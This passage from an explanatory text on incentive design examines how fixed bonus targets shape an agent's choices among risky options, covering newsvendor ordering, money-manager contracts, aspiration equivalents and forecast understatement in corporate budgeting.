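In a 1989 field study cited by Chen and colleagues, Merchant and Manzoni found that firms usually set targets that can be reached 80% to 90% of the time. For a shop with a cost of 4, this means a target of 600 to 1,200, which yields only 31% to 56% of the maximum expected profit. Such targets suit a risk-neutral principal only if the margin on the product is thin. A risk-averse principal would want a smaller order, and so a target somewhat below 3,600.

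### Prices, revenue and several shops

The agent may also be free to set the price. Shi, Zhao and Xia analyse this case in *The setting of profit targets for target oriented divisions* (2010), and Shi and Guo's chapter builds on their article. They assume that a price rise of 1% reduces demand by b%, where b is more than 1. The price that makes success most likely is then b/(b − 1) times the unit cost, whatever the target. With a unit cost of 4 and b = 2, the agent charges 8 whether the target is 1,000 or 10,000, and the target affects only the size of the order. Shi and Guo also derive the best target for a risk-neutral firm. The agent reaches it with probability 1 − 1/b, which is again cost divided by price.

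A firm with several shops has a further problem if it must reach a target of its own. Suppose it needs 3,600 and gives each of two shops a target of 1,800. Neither shop can earn more than 1,800 from an order of 300, so a good year in one can't make up for a bad year in the other. If their demands are independent, the firm succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Even so, Shi and colleagues show that, for two identical divisions that set their own prices, half the firm's target is the best target for each whenever b is 2 or more, so asking each for more than half doesn't help.

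Adding a revenue target can make the agent order more. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2011), in *Optimal ordering and pricing decisions for a target oriented newsvendor*, find that when an agent must reach both a profit target and a revenue target, the chance of success depends critically on how the profit margin compares with the ratio of the two targets. The shop's margin is 60% of the price. If the profit target is at least 60% of the revenue target, the revenue target changes nothing, because any result that meets the profit target with an order of T/6 also meets the revenue target. But if the agent needs a profit of 1,800 and a revenue of 6,000, it must order at least 600. An order of 600 is the right one, but every order from 600 to 1,050 has the same 40% chance of success. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid ordering 1,050, even though the expected profit from that order is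 only 800.

Some researchers have sought a compromise between expected profit and the chance of success. Parlar and Weng, in *Balancing desirable but conflicting objectives in the newsvendor problem*, measure success against the order's own expected profit instead of a fixed number. In the shop, the chance that an order of q units reaches its own expected profit is 1 − q/1,000 + q²/2,000,000. This is 58% for an order of 600, 74.5% for an order of 300 and 100% for an order of nothing. An agent that maximised only this chance would therefore order nothing, and so do even worse than with a fixed target. *Bicriteria optimization in the newsvendor problem with uniformly distributed demand* (2012) derives a formula for balancing this chance against expected profit when demand is uniform, as it is here.

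These calculations assume that someone knows the distribution of demand. Wang, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Data-driven ordering policies for target oriented newsvendor with censored demand*, develop ways to use past records to choose an order, including records that show only sales. Sales understate demand whenever the shop runs out, and a shop whose agent has a target of 1,800 runs out 70% of the time. Its records never show daily sales above 300 units, so without a correction the principal could take them as evidence that 300 is about the right order.

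## When can one fixed target make the agent choose as the principal would?

A fixed target does no harm when the option most likely to reach it is also the one that the principal prefers. If X* is the preferred option, the principal needs a number T for which

P(X* ≥ T) > P(X ≥ T) for every other option X

The inequality must be strict, because an agent who faces a tie could choose either option. This rules out targets below the worst possible result, which every option reaches, and targets above the best, which no option reaches.

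Projects H, J and K from the last section meet the condition. With a target of 80, the agent ranked H last, although H had by far the highest average. Only H can bring in more than 85, so any target above 85 and up to 500 makes the agent choose H. The principal could therefore have removed the distortion by raising the target from 80 to 90.

### Two options always have a suitable target

If the agent has only two options and the principal is not indifferent between them, a suitable target always exists. Suppose the principal prefers X* to Y. Expected utility is a weighted average of the success chances at all possible targets, so if Y were at least as likely as X* to succeed at every target, Y's expected utility would be at least as high as X*'s. X* must therefore be more likely than Y to succeed at some target.

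The proof requires only that the principal never prefers less to more. It uses the theorem linking dominance to expected utility. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, credits this theorem to Massé and Morlat, and several economists rediscovered it after them.

In the opening example, the principal can choose from a range of targets. One who prefers the gamble B to the certain 11 million of option A can set any target above 11 million and up to 30 million, and one who prefers A can set any target above 5 million and up to 11 million.

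### Three options may have none

A third option can make every target fail. Consider these three, with results in tens of millions:

| Option | Possible results | Average | Success chance, targets above 0 and up to 0.5 | Success chance, targets above 0.5 and up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 (probability 0.49), 0.5 (0.50) or 0 (0.01) | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| M | 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
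| N | 1 (0.5) or 0 (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A risk-neutral principal prefers L by a wide margin, but the agent chooses M for targets between 0 and 0.5 and N for targets between 0.5 and 1. The value gap is 0.24, or 2.4 million, throughout this range. For targets below 0 or above 1, all three options tie.

Almost any other principal would also want L. If a result of 0 has utility 0 and a result of 1 has utility 1, L has the highest expected utility whenever the utility of 0.5 is between 0.02 and 0.98. Only a principal who cares almost exclusively about avoiding 0, or almost exclusively about reaching 1, would agree with the agent.

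The result for two options still holds for each pair. A target of 1 makes L more attractive to the agent than M, and a target of 0.5 makes L more attractive than N, but no single target does both. If the principal could forbid one of these two alternatives to L, a suitable target would exist again, either 0.5 with M forbidden or 1 with N forbidden.

At each target, L's chance of success is only 0.01 below that of the best option, which does far worse than L at the other target. Expected utility depends on the chances at both targets, but an agent with a fixed target considers only one, so a lead of 0.01 there is enough to make it choose the rival over L.

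### Symmetric results and a risk-neutral principal

Some families of options have a suitable target no matter how many options they contain. In the simplest families, every option has a symmetric distribution. DellaVigna and LiCalzi proved that the right target for a risk-neutral principal is then the highest available mean.

Spread doesn't affect the agent's choice, because each option reaches its own mean half the time however wide its spread. Suppose two options are normally distributed, one with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 40, the other with a mean of 109 and a standard deviation of 1. With a target of 110, the first succeeds half the time and the second only 16% of the time. The agent therefore chooses the first, accepting forty times the standard deviation for one more unit of mean. A risk-neutral principal would want that choice, but most risk-averse principals would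 hate it.

DellaVigna and LiCalzi also assume that every option has some chance of a result in any range, however far from its mean. Without this assumption, options with different means can be equally likely to reach the target. For example, a coin toss between 0 and 20 has a higher mean than one between 0 and 18, but both reach a target of 10 half the time. Even then, an option with a lower mean is never more likely to reach the target, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

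### A manager who controls the risk

Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, arrived at the same target from contract theory. They asked which pay scheme is best for an investor who hires a money manager, without assuming it would be a bonus. In their model, both parties are risk-neutral. The manager first decides whether to make an effort, at a personal cost c. Without effort, the manager can buy only a safe asset with a known return. With effort, the manager can choose how much risk to take, and the mean return rises with risk up to an efficient level and then falls. The investor sees only the final return, so pay can depend only on that.

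The manager has limited liability, meaning pay can't fall below a set minimum, here zero. Pay also can't fall as the return rises, because the manager could then gain by destroying some of the return.

When returns are symmetric, a bonus contract with its threshold at the highest mean return is as good for the investor as any contract could be. The manager takes the efficient risk and earns the bonus half the time, so a bonus of 2c exactly covers c, the cost of effort. If the safe return is below the threshold, a manager who makes no effort never earns the bonus.

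A share of the return would also lead a risk-neutral manager to choose the efficient risk, but it costs the investor more. Suppose a fund never makes a loss and earns a safe 4 million without effort or an average of 10 million with it, and the effort costs the manager 300,000. The manager needs at least 5% of the return for the extra 6 million to justify the effort. That share pays 500,000 on average, but the manager would have received 200,000 without any effort. Limited liability prevents the investor from charging the manager this 200,000 in advance. A bonus of 600,000 for reaching 10 million costs only 300,000 on average.

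Palomino and Prat also show that two familiar pay schemes can't make the manager take the efficient amount of risk. He takes too much if pay rises more and more steeply with the return, because he gains more from a good surprise than he loses from an equally bad one, and too little if pay rises more and more slowly. A bonus with its threshold at the mean return avoids both problems, because a little more risk moves as many results from above the threshold to below it as from below to above.

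The bonus isn't the only scheme with this property. Suppose returns are symmetric around their mean and the highest available mean is 110. Pay could then rise in a straight line from nothing at a return of 90 to a cap at 130, provided that the safe return is 90 or less. Any portfolio with a mean of 110 would have expected pay of half the cap, whatever its risk, because the higher pay for results above the mean balances the lower pay for results below it. Any portfolio with a lower mean would have lower expected pay.

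Palomino and Prat warn that their results require both parties to be risk-neutral. A risk-averse manager would choose the same portfolio under a bonus, but would demand extra pay for the bonus's uncertainty, so a smoother scheme might be cheaper. If the investor is risk-averse, the portfolio with the highest mean return is no longer the one the investor wants. The model also assumes that an idle manager cannot gamble. Without that assumption, the best contract usually distorts risk to some extent.

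### Distributions that cross in the right order

Symmetry is sufficient, but Palomino and Prat prove a more general result. When two portfolios have the same mean, the safer one is more likely to reach a low target and the riskier one is more likely to reach a high target. They assume that this order changes only once as the target rises, at a point we can call the pair's switching target. They also assume that the switching target never falls when either portfolio becomes riskier.

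The agent prefers the efficient portfolio to a safer one if the target is above that pair's switching target, and to a riskier one if the target is below that pair's switching target. Switching targets rise with risk, so those for safer portfolios all lie below those for riskier ones, and a target between the two groups makes the efficient portfolio the most likely to succeed. When risk can vary continuously, only one target remains between them, the limit of the switching target as the risks of both portfolios approach the efficient level. Portfolios with lower means don't change the result, because a lower mean reduces the chance of success at every target.

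One of their examples has three portfolios, each equally likely to return any amount within its range. The low-risk portfolio returns between 4 and 6, the medium-risk one between 3.2 and 7.2, and the high-risk one between 0 and 10. The investor wants the medium-risk portfolio because its mean return is 5.2, while the other two average 5.

| Target | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
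| 4.5 | 75% | 67.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 5.2 | 40% | 50% | 48% |
| 5.5 | 25% | 42.5% | 45% |

The manager chooses the medium-risk portfolio if the target is between 4.8 and about 5.33, the low-risk one if it is lower, and the high-risk one if it is higher. Palomino and Prat give a wider range for medium risk, from 4.5 to 5.833, which would be correct if the medium-risk portfolio returned between 3.5 and 7.5.

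They then change the shape of the medium-risk portfolio but not its mean, so that it returns between 3 and 5 with probability 0.6 and between 5 and 9 with probability 0.4, again with all results in each range equally likely. The manager now prefers medium risk to low risk only if the target is above 5.25, and to high risk only if it is below 4.5, so no target does both. At a target of 5, for example, the medium-risk portfolio succeeds 40% of the time and each of the others 50%. A useful target can at best make medium risk tie with low risk, which happens at targets of 3 or less.

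A bonus in two steps solves the problem. Suppose the manager earns 10,000 for a return of at least 3 and a further 20,000 for a return of at least 6:

| Portfolio | Chance of reaching 3 | Chance of reaching 6 | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Medium risk | 1 | 0.3 | 16,000 |
| High risk | 0.7 | 0.4 | 15,000 |

The manager chooses medium risk as long as the second bonus is less than three times the first. Two steps also work for L, M and N. With equal bonuses at 0.5 and 1, L earns 1.48 bonuses on average, while M and N each earn 1. But the manager's attitude to risk now matters, because there are three levels of pay. A very cautious manager might still choose M, which is certain to earn one bonus, to avoid L's 1% chance of earning none.

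Ordered switching targets also explain why the shop in the last section had a suitable target although its profits are not symmetric. A smaller order is more likely than a larger one to reach any profit that both can earn, but it can't reach anything higher. The switching target for the two orders is therefore the most that the smaller one can earn, which is 6 per unit ordered. If the shop can order only in hundreds, the next order below the right one of 600 is 500, which can earn at most 3,000, so any target above 3,000 and up to 3,600 leads the agent to order 600. If the shop can order any quantity, the only suitable target is 3,600.

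That target was twice the highest expected profit. Palomino and Prat's example of the lognormal distribution gives a milder case in which the target should exceed the mean. A result is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, so it is always positive and occasionally very large. Two lognormal portfolios with the same mean μ, whose logarithms have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, switch at

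μ × exp(σ₁σ₂/2)

The right target is therefore μ × exp(σ²/2), where μ and σ are the efficient portfolio's values. If the mean μ is 100 and σ is 0.4, the target is 108.3 and the agent reaches it 34% of the time. If the target were 100, the efficient portfolio would reach it 42% of the time, but a slightly safer portfolio would reach it more often, so the agent would take too little risk.

### The right target for a risk-averse principal

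A risk-averse principal wants less risk than the highest mean may require, so the target has to be lower. For normally distributed results, elementary geometry shows how much lower. Suppose the principal values an option with mean m and standard deviation s at

m − γs²/2

where γ measures the principal's aversion to risk. The preferred option has mean m* and standard deviation s*. The right target is then

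T = m* − γs*²

The preferred option's certain equivalent is γs*²/2 below its mean, so the target is a further γs*²/2 below the certain equivalent. In the division's example, γ is 0.05 and the preferred option has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Its certain equivalent is therefore 90 and the target is 80, which is why the principal lost nothing by setting that target.

To derive the rule, plot the options as before, with s on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical one. Options that the principal values equally lie on a curve that rises ever more steeply, with a slope of γs. At the preferred option, the slope is γs*. The tangent line there is

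m = m* + γs*(s − s*)

and it meets the vertical axis, where s is 0, at m* − γs*². This is the proposed target.

Now suppose that the set of available points is convex, which means that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. The points that the principal would like better than the preferred option all lie above the curve. They also form a convex set, and none of them is available. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, and the only line that can do so here is the tangent. All available options must therefore lie on or below it:

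m ≤ T + γs* × s

Subtracting T and dividing by s gives

(m − T)/s ≤ γs*

The left side is the ratio the agent maximises. The preferred option reaches the limit of γs*, so no other option can have a higher success chance.

With the right target, the agent succeeds with probability Φ(γs*), where Φ is the normal probability used in the last section. For a risk-neutral principal, γ is 0, so the target equals the highest mean and the agent succeeds half the time, as in the symmetric case. A risk-averse principal should set a target that the agent reaches more than half the time. The success rates of 80% to 90% that Merchant and Manzoni found in firms would suit a principal for whom γs* is between about 0.84 and 1.28. In the division's example, γs* is 1.

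Convexity is a natural assumption for investments. Arzac notes that when an investor can divide money between normally distributed assets, the available combinations of mean and standard deviation always form a convex set. The assumption is less natural for a manager who must choose one of a few indivisible projects. Of the three projects in the last section, the principal preferred the middle one, but no target could make the manager choose it. The rule gives a target of 69 for that project, but at 69 the ratios are 1.1, 1 and 1.03, so the middle project is the least likely to succeed. If the manager could combine the other two to get the same standard deviation as the middle one with a higher mean, the principal would no longer want the middle one.

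### When a safe asset is available

The rule can also fail if the agent can hold a riskless asset. Suppose the agent divides a fund between a riskless asset that returns 4 and a risky one with a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. A principal with a γ of 0.03 would want half the money in each, which gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 10. The rule sets the target at 7 − 0.03 × 100 = 4. The riskless asset is certain to reach that target, so the agent puts everything into it.

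Changing the target doesn't help. At any target below 4, the safe asset is still certain to succeed. At any target above 4, the chance of success rises with the share in the risky asset, so the agent puts everything there. The available mixes all lie on one straight line, which is also the tangent, and the safe asset is where that line meets the vertical axis. *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics* (Atwood, Watts and Helmers, 1985) reports a matching result by Pyle and Turnovsky. For distributions fully described by their mean and variance, choices based on the chance of falling short can agree with expected utility, but not when the investor can borrow or lend without risk.

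If an asset is only close to riskless, a suitable target still exists in principle but is very hard to hit. Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, consider an investor with one asset like a bond, with a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5%, and two riskier assets like stocks. They calculate the best portfolio for each of three purposes, using a different aversion to risk for each. The table adds the target that the rule gives for each portfolio.

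| Portfolio | γ | Mean return | Standard deviation | Right target | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 3.80 | 10.23% | 12.30% | 4.5% | 68% |
| Education | 2.71 | 12.18% | 16.57% | 4.7% | 67% |
| Bequest | 0.88 | 26.35% | 49.13% | 5.2% | 67% |

The standard deviation quadruples from the first portfolio to the last, while the target rises by only 0.7 percentage points. If the investor gave an agent the retirement money with a target of 5.2%, the agent would choose the bequest portfolio. By the investor's own formula, using that portfolio for retirement is equivalent to a guaranteed loss of about 19%, while the right portfolio is equivalent to a guaranteed gain of 7.4%. The mistake would also be hard to notice from the agent's record, because the agent reaches the target about two years in three in either case.

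The least risky mix of the three assets has a mean return of about 5.4%. If the target is higher than that, the agent would want to borrow without limit to buy more of the riskier assets. For this reason, Palomino and Prat rule out unlimited short selling (selling borrowed assets).

In Das and colleagues' method, the investor names a threshold and the highest acceptable chance of falling short of it, then chooses the portfolio with the highest mean return that meets this limit, rather than maximising the chance of success. The retirement portfolio follows from a threshold of −10% and a 5% chance of falling short. They argue that people can state these two numbers more easily than their aversion to risk. The second number also avoids much of the sensitivity in the table, because it limits risk directly. This instruction works when the investor can check the adviser's portfolio, but a principal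 who sees only the final result can't tell whether the agent kept the chance of a shortfall within the limit.

### Targets that follow past results

All of these rules require the principal to know something about the best available option. DellaVigna and LiCalzi show that in a symmetric world, a target can reach the right level without such knowledge if it follows past results. In their model, a person makes the same choice again and again, each time picks the option most likely to reach the current target, and then adjusts the target to the average result so far. If x is the latest result and t counts the earlier ones, including the starting target, the change is

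new target = old target + (x − old target)/(t + 1)

They prove that the target almost surely converges to the highest available mean, wherever it starts. If the target is below that mean, the person chooses an option whose mean is above the target, so the average tends to rise. If the target is above it, every option has a mean below the target, so the average tends to fall. Chance can move the average the wrong way at first, but each new result changes it less than the one before, and the tendency toward the highest mean eventually outweighs chance.

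Palomino and Prat's first three portfolios illustrate the process. If the target starts at 4.5, the agent chooses low risk, whose mean of 5 raises the average. Once the target passes 4.8, the agent changes to medium risk, and the average settles near 5.2. If the target starts at 6, the agent chooses high risk, whose mean of 5 lowers the average. Once the average falls below 5.33, the agent changes to medium risk in this case too.

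The process can settle on the wrong option when results are not symmetric. In one of DellaVigna and LiCalzi's counterexamples, the first option is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The second pays −1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.1. At targets of −1 or less, the agent chooses the second option because it always succeeds. But its mean is above −1, so the average eventually rises past −1. At any higher target up to 10, the second option succeeds only 10% of the time and the first at least 31% of the time, so the agent switches to the first option and the target settles at 0.

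The agent ends up with the lower mean and about six times the standard deviation. Since there are only two options, a suitable fixed target does exist. With a target of −1, the agent would choose the second option every time, but the adjustment moves the target away from −1.

DellaVigna and LiCalzi suggest that experts may learn to make risk-neutral choices by adjusting their own targets in this way, but they knew of no experiments testing this. If a principal used the rule in a bonus contract, the agent would have to consider only the current year's bonus. An agent who looks ahead has a reason to avoid very good results, because they make later targets harder to reach. The rule also leads to the highest mean, whatever the principal's attitude to risk. In the division's example it would settle at 110, which is right for a risk-neutral principal but would leave a risk-averse one 20 worse off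 in every period.

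## How should the target be set, when the options are known and when they are not?

If every option's results follow a normal distribution and the available options form a convex set, the principal can find the right target from the preferred option's mean and standard deviation. Abbas and Matheson designed the aspiration equivalent for distributions of any shape. It is the target at which an option's chance of success equals its expected utility.

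### Exchanging probability and utility

Let F(x) be the probability that an option's result is at most x. F rises from 0 to 1 between the worst possible result and the best. The principal's utility function u does the same if the worst result has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Mathematically, the two are the same kind of curve, so they can trade places in the formula for expected utility:

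EU = ∫ u(x) F′(x) dx = 1 − ∫ F(x) u′(x) dx

where F′ and u′ are the slopes of the two curves. The left-hand integral averages utility, with weights that come from the probabilities. The right-hand one averages F, with weights that come from the utility function. Integration by parts leads from one to the other.

The certain equivalent c comes from simplifying F. It replaces the uncertain option with a sure result, so that F jumps from 0 to 1 at c, while expected utility stays the same. The aspiration equivalent a comes from simplifying u instead. It replaces the utility function with a step from 0 to 1 at a, again without changing expected utility. The expected value of such a step is the chance of reaching it, so

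u(c) = EU = P(X ≥ a)

Abbas and Cadenbach (2018), in *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*, explain why a utility can equal a probability, using five rules of choice from which expected utility follows. Someone who accepts the rules can match each result with a gamble between the best and worst results that they value equally. For example, they value a result with utility 0.6 the same as a 60% chance of the best result and a 40% chance of the worst. Replacing every result this way reduces the whole option to one such gamble, and its chance of the best result is the option's expected utility. The aspiration equivalent is the target that the option's actual results have this same chance of reaching.

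Abbas and Matheson work through an option whose result lies between 0 and 200, with a triangular distribution that peaks at 100. The principal has an exponential utility function with a risk aversion of 0.03:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−0.03x)) / (1 − e^(−6))

The average of e^(−0.03x) over the triangle is ((1 − e^(−3))/3)², or about 0.1003. Expected utility is therefore 0.8997/0.9975 = 0.902, slightly more than the 0.899 printed in the paper. The aspiration equivalent is about 44, because F(x) is x²/20,000 up to the peak and equals 1 − 0.902 = 0.098 at that point. The certain equivalent, the sure result with a utility of 0.902, is about 77.

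The same option has a different aspiration equivalent for each attitude to risk:

| Risk aversion | Certain equivalent | Aspiration equivalent | Chance of reaching the aspiration equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 (risk-seeking) | 123 | 156 | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 78 | 69% |
| 0.03 | 77 | 44 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 46 | 14 | 99% |

The aspiration equivalent is an easier target than the certain equivalent for a cautious principal and a harder one for a risk-seeking principal. Abbas and Matheson use this in an example where a brokerage firm wants to advertise a high target for a new fund and can choose among three managers who differ only in their attitude to risk. Each manager would set the target at their own aspiration equivalent, which is $2.0 million for the boldest, $1.4 million for the next and $1.1 million for the most cautious. The boldest would reach their target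 only about 44% of the time, and the most cautious about 74%. Because the fund is the same in all three cases, a higher target doesn't indicate greater skill.

An exact aspiration equivalent may not exist if an option has only a few possible results. Option B from the opening example has an expected utility of about 0.76 for the square-root principal. Its success chance is 1 for targets up to 5 million and 0.6 for higher targets up to 30 million, so no target gives 0.76. Abbas and Matheson avoid this problem by assuming that F rises continuously.

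### Three requirements for a target

Abbas and Matheson set three requirements for a target. It must allow a choice between options. An agent who maximises the chance of reaching it must also maximise the principal's expected utility. When forecasts change, there must be a transparent way to change the target that is consistent with the principal's preferences. They compare three ways of setting the target, each of which gives every option its own.

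Percentiles cannot be used to choose between options because they don't depend on the principal's utility function. For example, if each option's target were its median outcome, every option would reach its target half the time, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

The certain equivalent depends on utility, and a principal who ranks options by it will choose well. But the best option is not the one most likely to reach its own certain equivalent. For normal results, the certain equivalent is γs²/2 below the mean, so the chance of reaching it is Φ(γs/2), which is higher for riskier options. In the earlier example of the division, the principal's preferred option has a standard deviation of 20 and is worth 90 to the principal, and it reaches 90 in 69% of cases. The option with a standard deviation of 60 is worth only 10, but it reaches 10 in 93% of cases, so an agent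 choosing between the two would take it.

Setting each option's target at its aspiration equivalent avoids this fault, because the chance of reaching that target equals the option's expected utility. The agent and the principal therefore rank the options in the same order. Abbas and Matheson call this a win-win situation, since the option that gives the agent the best chance of the bonus also gives the principal the highest expected utility.

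### One target for all the options

The win-win result requires the target to change with the option the agent picks. An ordinary bonus contract has just one target, and setting it at the aspiration equivalent of the best option, as the principal might naturally do, can fail.

Suppose a risk-neutral principal measures utility from 0 at no profit to 1 at a profit of 100 million. Project Q makes a profit of between 20 and 100 million and project R between 53 and 57 million, with all values in each range equally likely.

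| Project | Average | Aspiration equivalent | Chance of reaching its own aspiration equivalent | Chance of reaching 52 | Chance of reaching 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 60 | 52 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| R | 55 | 54.8 | 55% | 100% | 0 |

If each project has its own target, the agent chooses Q, as the principal wants. If the principal sets a single target of 52 million, the agent chooses R, which is certain to reach it, and the principal loses 5 million on average. If the single target is 60 million, the agent chooses Q.

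A common target set at the best option's aspiration equivalent is safe if no rival has a higher aspiration equivalent. Each rival reaches its own aspiration equivalent with a probability equal to its expected utility, which is lower than the best option's. Its chance of reaching a common target at least that high can be no greater. R fails this test because its aspiration equivalent is 54.8 million, above Q's 52 million. But a rival that fails the test doesn't always lead the agent to choose the wrong option. If R's profit ranged from 30 to 80 million, its aspiration equivalent would be 52.5 million, yet it would reach 52 million only 56% of the time and the agent would choose Q.

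The principal therefore has to check the other options too, and for some sets of options no common target works. If each option has its own target, the principal must know which option the agent picked and what that option's forecast was. A principal who knows all the forecasts could tell the agent which option to take. Option-specific targets are useful when the principal can explain the utility function to the agent and leave the forecasts and calculations to them.

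### The ends of the scale matter

The aspiration equivalent also depends on which results have utilities of 0 and 1. This choice doesn't affect how options rank by expected utility, but it can greatly change a common target. Neither Q nor R can earn less than 20 million, so the principal could start the scale there. Q's expected utility would then be 0.5, its aspiration equivalent would be 60 million, and the agent would choose Q. If the firm then added a third project that nobody would choose but that might earn nothing, the scale would have to start at 0 again, the target would return to 52 million, and the agent could pick the wrong one of Q and R.

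For a risk-averse principal, the target is especially sensitive to the lower end of the scale. In the triangular example, moving that end from 0 to −100 lowers the aspiration equivalent from 44 to about 10, even though the option and the principal's attitude to risk stay the same.

A normal distribution has no worst result, so the principal must choose where the scale starts. If the principal in the division's example starts it at 0 and puts no upper limit on results, the preferred option has an expected utility of 0.989 and an aspiration equivalent of about 54. With a common target of 54, the agent takes the certain 70 and the principal loses 20. With a common target of 90, the preferred option's certain equivalent, the principal would lose only 3.4, and with the right target of 80, nothing. The certain equivalent can therefore do better as a common target than the aspiration equivalent,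 even though it fails Abbas and Matheson's test.

### When the forecast changes

Abbas and Matheson's rule for updating a target keeps the principal's attitude to risk constant. In their example, a manager has a revenue target of $3 million for a project that could bring in anything from $0 to $10 million, forecast as a Beta(4,6) distribution, a hump-shaped curve with an average of $4 million. The manager then finds an alternative with a Beta(6,3) distribution and an average of about $6.7 million. This alternative has a 99% chance of reaching the old target, and Abbas and Matheson worry that the manager might put in less effort with such an easy target.

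They find the exponential utility function that makes $3 million the aspiration equivalent of the original project, then use it to calculate the aspiration equivalent of the alternative, which becomes the new target.

Their figures don't match the distributions they name. They give the original project an 85% chance of reaching $3 million, which would be right for a Beta(5,6) distribution, but a standard Beta(4,6) gives 73%. The recalculated results are:

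| | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the old target with the old project | 85% | 73% |
| Risk tolerance (1 divided by risk aversion) | $2.3 million | $3.0 million |
| New target | $4.1 million | $4.5 million |
| Chance of reaching the new target with the new project | 95% | 91% |

Either way, the target rises and so does the manager's chance of reaching it.

The rule works well only to the extent that the original target reflects the principal's attitude to risk. If negotiation had happened to set the original target at $4 million, the rule would imply a risk tolerance of about $13 million, more than four times as high, and a new target of $5.7 million. A principal who knows their risk tolerance would do better to calculate both targets from it.

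### Forecasts that the agent has a reason to understate

The updating example also shows why an agent might hide good news. A manager who reports the alternative gets a new target and has a 91% chance of meeting it, while one who adopts the alternative without reporting it keeps the old target and has a 99% chance. The win-win result compares reporting with the manager's position before the discovery, but the manager will compare it with keeping quiet.

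Understating forecasts can also change which option the agent picks. Suppose each of projects Q and R has its own target and the agent understates both forecasts by 2 million, so that Q seems to range from 18 to 98 million and R from 51 to 55 million. Q's target falls to 51.6 million, which raises its true chance of success only from 60% to 60.5%. R's target falls to about 52.9 million, which R is certain to exceed, so its chance rises from 55% to 100%. The agent now chooses R instead of Q. A small understatement helps R much more because R's possible results are so close together that a slightly lower target is below all of them.

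In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argues that this problem is widespread in corporate budgeting. Managers have information that their superiors need to set good targets, but a bonus for reaching the target rewards them for withholding it. Superiors expect this and exaggerate what the managers can do, so neither side has a reason to give an accurate estimate. Jensen adds that this also harms coordination between departments, which companies also use budgets to manage.

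Jensen describes a company where senior executives based the overall profit target on Wall Street analysts' estimates. Business unit heads then submitted forecasts that they were very likely to achieve, and these always added up to less than the target. The chief executive and the unit heads negotiated over the difference, and the better negotiators got smaller shares of it. Over five years, net income was the only budgeted figure the company achieved. Revenues and expenses were at least 10% above or below their budgets.

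Jensen proposes keeping budgets but removing targets from pay, which would instead rise linearly with results. Forecasts would then have no effect on the agent's pay, so the agent would gain nothing by forecasting too low. Jensen believes productivity could sometimes improve by as much as 50–100%, but acknowledges that the evidence on the costs of existing systems is not extensive. Under linear pay, however, the agent's own attitude to risk again affects the choice, which it does not under a simple bonus.

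Another remedy is to penalise low forecasts. In Sikdar's *Targets & Resources*, an agent who knows more than the principal about a project announces a target for its output. The principal provides more resources for a higher target, but ties the agent's pay to performance relative to that target. An agent who understates the project's potential gets an easier target but fewer resources. This can work only if the project needs the resources enough that losing them outweighs the benefit of the easier target.

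The principal could also ignore forecasts and base each new target on past results. But then a good result leads to a harder target, so agents may hold back, a problem known as the ratchet effect. *How do targets shape trust and motivation* reports research in which managers build roughly 60% of past performance into new targets where trust is low and 27% where it is high. The smaller adjustment gives employees more reason to keep working after they reach a target.

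### Setting a target before the options are known

A principal who sets the target before hearing any forecasts, and doesn't revise it, gives the agent no reason to understate them. But the principal then has to choose the target without knowing the options. Hupman and Abbas used their simulations to find the best target in this case. In their model, the principal knows how many projects the agent will choose from and how the projects' means and variances tend to vary, but not which projects will turn up. The best target is the one with the smallest average value gap over 10,000 simulated decisions.

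The base case has a risk-neutral principal and two projects, whose means and variances vary independently between 0 and 1. The best target was 0.5, the midpoint of the range of means, and the value gap also varied least from one decision to another at this target.

The base case is simple enough to solve exactly. If one project has a mean above the target and the other a mean below it, the agent always picks the better one. The agent can go wrong only when both means are on the same side of the target, and a target in the middle makes that least likely. If the standard deviations are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average value gap with a target of T is

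[T³ + (1 − T)³] / 18

which gives these results:

| Target | How often the agent picks the worse project | Average loss when it does | Average value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 16% | 0.16 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.11 | 0.014 |

The best target halves both the number of mistakes and their average size, so on the earlier scale of $50 million, the average loss per decision falls from about $2.8 million to $0.7 million. Even the worst of these targets is much better than choosing at random, which would lose 0.167 on average, or $8.3 million.

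Hupman and Abbas write that they drew variances between 0 and 1. That would make the average gaps half as large as drawing standard deviations would, or about 0.028 at a target of 0. They report about 0.05, which suggests that they drew standard deviations. The best target is 0.5 in both cases.

### More projects call for a higher target

The best target rises with the number of projects but never exceeds 1, the highest possible mean. Hupman and Abbas explain that a larger set is more likely to include a project with a high mean and a low variance, and that a high target is needed to make the agent choose it.

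A risk-neutral principal can be sure of the right choice if the target lies between the two highest means, because then only the best project has a better than even chance of success. With n projects, the probability that exactly one mean is above the target T is

n(1 − T)Tⁿ⁻¹

This is largest when T is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two projects, 0.83 for six and 0.95 for twenty. These targets may not give the smallest average value gap, which also depends on how much value each mistake loses, but they show why a target of 0.5 becomes too low as the number of projects grows. With twenty projects, about ten have means above 0.5, and the agent may pick one of them for its low variance.

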